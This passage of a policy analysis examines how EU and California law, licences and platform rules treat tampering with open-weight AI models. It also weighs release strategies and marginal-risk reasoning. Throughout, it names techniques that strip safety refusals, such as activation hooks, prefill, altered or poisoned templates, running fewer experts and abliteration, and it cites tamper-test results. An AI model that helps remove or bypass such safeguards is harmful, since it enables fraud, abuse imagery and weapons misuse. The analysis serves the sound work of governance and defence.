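Providers of systemic-risk models can use a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires developers to decide before release whether the risks are acceptable, and to leave a safety margin that allows for safeguards "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". It does not tell them to assume that every safeguard will fail.

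Several other parts of the Code bear on changes to the pipeline:

- Developers should consider the system architecture, the software around the model and the computing power available when it runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee these, partly because they can affect how well safeguards work.
- Possible sources of risk include model configurations, the release strategy and "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails".
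- Safeguards must be robust enough under attack, given how the developer distributes the model.
- Testers must be at least as good at drawing out dangerous capabilities as the people likely to misuse the model.

Together, these provisions seem to cover hooks, prefill and altered templates. A developer who releases weights and tests only the default configuration would have trouble arguing that its testers matched a realistic attacker. However, Samwald and colleagues give fine-tuning and jailbreaks as their examples of attack and don't name pipeline tampering. A developer could test only those two and claim to have followed the Code.

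The Code is less well suited to accidental tampering. Developers must update their risk report when a model's capabilities or other relevant properties change materially. The Code's examples include an increase in the computing power used to run the model, but in the loop-count experiments the danger came from a decrease. The examples aren't exhaustive, so a developer who learned that settings that use less computing power removed refusals might still have to update the report. But the Code is mainly about large-scale dangers, such as weapons of mass destruction, major cyberattacks and loss of control. A configuration that makes a model more willing to write fraudulent emails would probably not be covered.

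If the risks become unacceptable, the Code's options include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. None of these affects copies people have already downloaded, so an open-weight developer has to get the release decision right beforehand. The developer's report must also describe foreseeable conditions in which its safety case would no longer hold. That would be a natural place to list untested templates, reduced numbers of experts and other settings, though the Code doesn't ask for one.

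Regulators could run these tests themselves. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also request access to the models, including their source code. Evaluators of an open-weight model already have everything they need to change the pipeline.

### Two EU rules that don't depend on compute

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act to ban systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic abuse material.

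The amended text, which appears in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies to providers of systems whose purpose is to make such material. It also applies to providers of systems that lack adequate safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly make it "without requiring significant technical modification". The test depends on what people can do with the system, not on training compute.

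The text doesn't define what makes a technical modification significant. If the word refers to effort, deleting an output filter or changing one setting is insignificant, and a provider whose safeguards fail that easily could be breaking the law. If it refers to the effect on the system, any change that disables a safeguard might be significant, and the provider wouldn't be breaking the law. The first reading fits the purpose of the ban better. The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) also support it, since under them providers are expected to consider foreseeable ways of circumventing their safeguards. A custom activation hook is harder to classify, because writing one takes some skill but running someone else's doesn't.

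The law treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and either prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. If users get around them, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system. The recitals mention open-source releases as an example. A developer who cannot recall a model presumably won't have to. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

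People who use a system to make this material also break the rule, including those who get around its safeguards or misuse a lawful system. The rule therefore covers a company that tampers with its own copy for this purpose, even if it never changes the weights. The amended Act reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from the duties of users, so the rule may not cover private individuals, and criminal law would have to deal with them.

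The AI Act also has a test for changes to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Anyone who substantially modifies such a system takes over the provider's duties for it. A modification is substantial if it changes the system's purpose, or if it affects the system's compliance and the original provider didn't plan for it in its compliance assessment. Suppose an employer runs a hiring tool on an open-weight model and, to save money, halves the number of experts the model uses. If the tool then assesses applicants less accurately or less fairly, the employer could become the provider, even though the weights haven't changed.

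This is probably the AI Act's best protection against accidental tampering. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must also tell the new one about known limitations and failure modes, unless the original provider had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. But the duties for these uses don't apply until December 2027, according to Mayer Brown, and most chatbots and coding assistants aren't high-risk systems.

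### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They must publish a report on each new frontier model, or "substantially modified version" of one, before or when they release it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

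The compute total under SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications by the developer. An operator who changes a downloaded model's pipeline, a supplier who poisons a template, and a host that swaps in a cheaper configuration have trained nothing, so they have no duties under the law. SB 53 also does not define "substantially modified", so it is unclear whether a developer must publish a new report when it ships a new default template or a faster low-compute mode.

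The incident rules refer to weights more directly. One type of reportable incident is unauthorised access to, modification of, or theft of a frontier model's weights that leads to death or injury. This suits a closed model that someone steals or sabotages, but hardly applies when the developer has given everyone permission to download and edit the weights. Another type covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, whatever happened to the weights. If someone used a tampered open-weight model in a mass-casualty attack, the developer would presumably have to report it once it knew, though it might never find out.

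### Licences and platform rules

A licence can cover people whom these laws leave out, because it applies to anyone who uses or redistributes the model. But developers who want the EU's open-source exemption can impose few restrictions, because the European Commission requires a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or, as Meta's Llama licences have done, requires companies with very many users to get separate permission.

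Developers can still prohibit uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate. A ban on using the model to develop weapons seems to qualify. A ban on removing refusals is less certain to qualify, since it restricts modification rather than use. It would also apply to safety researchers, who remove refusals in order to study them.

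Neither kind of clause does much to deter a deliberate operator on a private machine, who can ignore the licence with little risk of discovery. Licences are more useful against suppliers and hosts, who have public accounts, customers and reputations to lose. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which requires people who redistribute modified files to state prominently that they changed them. A repackager who altered the template of such a model without saying so would break the licence, whether or not the change was harmful. Enforcement depends on someone comparing the files, and the rule doesn't help when the supplier is malicious and anonymous. But it gives honest repackagers a reason to record their changes, and it gives platforms a simple reason to remove models with undisclosed changes.

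Platforms can act faster than regulators or courts. So far Hugging Face seems to pay more attention to what uploaders say a model is for than to how they changed it, judging by its removal of the GLM-5.3 version advertised for hacking. This approach spares researchers and people who just dislike excessive refusals, but uploaders can easily evade it by writing a blander description.

Pipeline tampering gives a platform even less to act on, because an operator may never upload the hook or decoding settings anywhere. A poisoned template does pass through the platform, so Hugging Face's decision not to treat it as a vulnerability is perhaps the clearest gap.

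### Ways to release a model

Full release and complete secrecy aren't a developer's only choices. The options differ in how much of the pipeline the developer continues to control:

| Option | What the developer can still do afterwards | Effect of pipeline tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Full release, including the base model | Publish advice and new versions | Can remove refusals and filters |
| Release without the base model | The same | Can still remove refusals |
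| Release without some capabilities | The same | Can't restore missing knowledge by itself, but can add search tools |
| Staged access, then full release | Monitor and withdraw access until the weights are out | Operators have little opportunity during the hosted stage, but full control later |
| Hosted access only | Monitor, filter, update and withdraw | Customers can change only what the host allows |

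Withholding the base model does the least to prevent tampering, since most tampering needs only the safety-trained model. It also hinders researchers, who use base models to study what safety training changes.

In staged access, a developer first offers a model through its own service or to selected users, and publishes the weights later. Casper and colleagues say this gives the developer a chance to watch for unexpected uses and change the safeguards or the release plan while that is still possible. Samwald and colleagues list staged access as an example of a safety measure. It is partly compatible with the EU's open-source exemption, since the Commission allows reasonable security checks on who gets access.

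Staged access can test a model under the wrong conditions in its early stages. If users send requests to the developer's own servers, the developer learns how the model behaves with the official template, the default decoding rule and all its experts running. Months of safe use under those conditions are weak evidence that the model will be safe on other people's machines. The trial would be much more informative if the developer gave some early testers the weights under contract and asked them to change the pipeline. Thinking Machines did at least stagger the release of its Inkling models.

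The filtering experiments suggest that, of the available options, leaving out dangerous capabilities is the least vulnerable to pipeline tampering. But developers can't yet rely on filtering to do this. Casper and colleagues point out that it didn't work when OpenAI tried it on gpt-oss, even though other researchers had succeeded with it in biology. Filtering seems to work better for whole scientific fields than for narrow topics. It is particularly difficult for cybersecurity, because attacking a system often requires the same knowledge as defending it.

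Hosted access gives the strongest protection against tampering by operators, since customers can't attach hooks or edit the template. They can still change the temperature or use prefill if the host allows it. However, everyone then depends on the host, which can also tamper with the pipeline. Customers of a closed model have fewer ways to detect this than customers of an open-weight one, because they can't run the official weights for comparison.

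### What is lost by not releasing weights

Open weights have large benefits. Casper and colleagues argue that open weights spread power over AI more widely and make much more research possible, and cite independent safety work on DeepSeek-R1, a model close to the frontier at the time. Research in this field has benefited too. Researchers found the refusal direction, the effect of running fewer loops and the weaknesses of tamper-resistant training by working on weights they could download, and they could not have done most of this through a chat window.

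Operators also gain things a host can't easily offer. They can keep confidential data on their own machines, continue using a version that works after the developer has moved on, and adapt the model to a language or task the developer neglected. Activation hooks, custom templates and flexible decoding have many ordinary uses, so a rule against changing the pipeline would forbid much of what makes open weights valuable.

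EU lawmakers gave similar reasons (research, innovation and economic growth) for exempting open-source models from some duties. They did not extend the exemption to models with systemic risk. That limit seems sensible, although training compute is a rough measure of danger and doesn't indicate how easily the safeguards can be removed.

### Should developers assume that every safeguard will fail?

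One position is that developers should treat a released model as if it had no safeguards. The argument is that someone will remove them, the developer can't repair the model afterwards, and an attacker can try many methods and use the best one. Tampering tests largely support this position for refusals. Every model in *TamperBench* became harmful under at least one attack, and prefill attacks alone worked on nearly all the large models FAR.AI tested. On this view, a developer should release weights only if the model would be acceptably safe without its refusals. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss roughly followed this reasoning.

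The other position is that a safeguard can be worth having even if a determined attacker can defeat it. Many people who might misuse a model are impulsive, unskilled or only mildly motivated, and a refusal may be enough to stop them. Most operators don't want to remove safeguards and benefit from defaults that work. Delaying an attacker also gives others time to prepare, for example by patching software flaws that a model could help attackers exploit.

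The value of tamper-resistant training depends on whether each attacker has to pay separately to remove a model's refusals. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model and removing its refusals costs $1,000. If everyone has to pay, most may give up. But if one person pays and uploads the modified model, the other 999 can download it. Raising the cost to $10,000 would then protect very little, unless it deterred everyone capable of doing the work.

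Pipeline tampering complicates this because the effort it takes depends on the method. Hooks are harder to share than edited weights, so attackers may have to keep doing the work themselves for longer. Prefill and decoding settings can be explained in a sentence or two, so using them takes little effort from the start.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to because they apply to different decisions. Developers deciding whether to release a model that could help build a biological weapon have to allow for the most capable attacker, so they should assume that refusals will fail. When choosing safeguards for a model that is safe enough to release, they should consider everyone else too. EU law already makes a similar distinction. The Code of Practice calls for a margin in case safeguards fail when a model poses systemic risk, while the ban on intimate images allows safeguards that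 make the harm sufficiently unlikely.

If a developer concludes that a model would be too dangerous without refusals, the fact that removing them takes some effort is a poor reason to publish the model.

### Comparing a model with what is already available

Supporters of open release often object that it is unfair to judge a model in isolation. What matters is its marginal risk, the difference it makes:

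marginal risk = expected harm if the developer releases the model − expected harm if it doesn't

If people can already download an equally capable model and strip its refusals, releasing another adds little danger. Withholding it would lose the benefits of release and barely hinder an attacker. Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models, and found that it might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available but would not substantially advance them.

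The argument is sound as far as it goes, but choosing what to compare is difficult. A comparison of the risk of deliberate misuse should test both models with their safeguards removed. A new model that refuses more requests than its rivals isn't safer in this respect if all of them comply equally after the same easy attack. Comparing a tampered open-weight model with a closed one that still has its filters and account checks would also be misleading, because the closed model's host can ban an abuser.

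For accidental tampering, the right comparison is between models in the configurations people actually use. Two models can be equally capable and equally easy to abliterate, but only one stops refusing when an operator lowers the number of experts. Releasing that model adds a risk that the existing models don't pose, which a comparison of worst-case capabilities would miss.

Small differences between releases also compound. If each new release allows 5% more harm than the one before, ten such increases raise the harm allowed by 63%. A developer can limit this by comparing every model with a fixed baseline as well as with its latest competitors.

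Existing rules include some of this reasoning, but with different baselines. SB 53 doesn't count information toward catastrophic risk if people can already get it in a similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind, so a developer can't excuse dangerous output by pointing to another company's open-weight model. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer doesn't have to protect a model from theft if the model is less capable than one that anyone can download.

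The Code also lets developers skip some tests for a model that is as safe as an earlier "safe reference model". The new model's benchmark scores must be no more than negligibly higher than the earlier model's, and it must have no known difference in architecture or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. Switching to a looped design, or to a router that can run fewer experts, could be such a difference. Developers would have to test whether it is before relying on the comparison, because equal scores at the default settings don't show that two models will be equally safe once someone else controls the pipeline.
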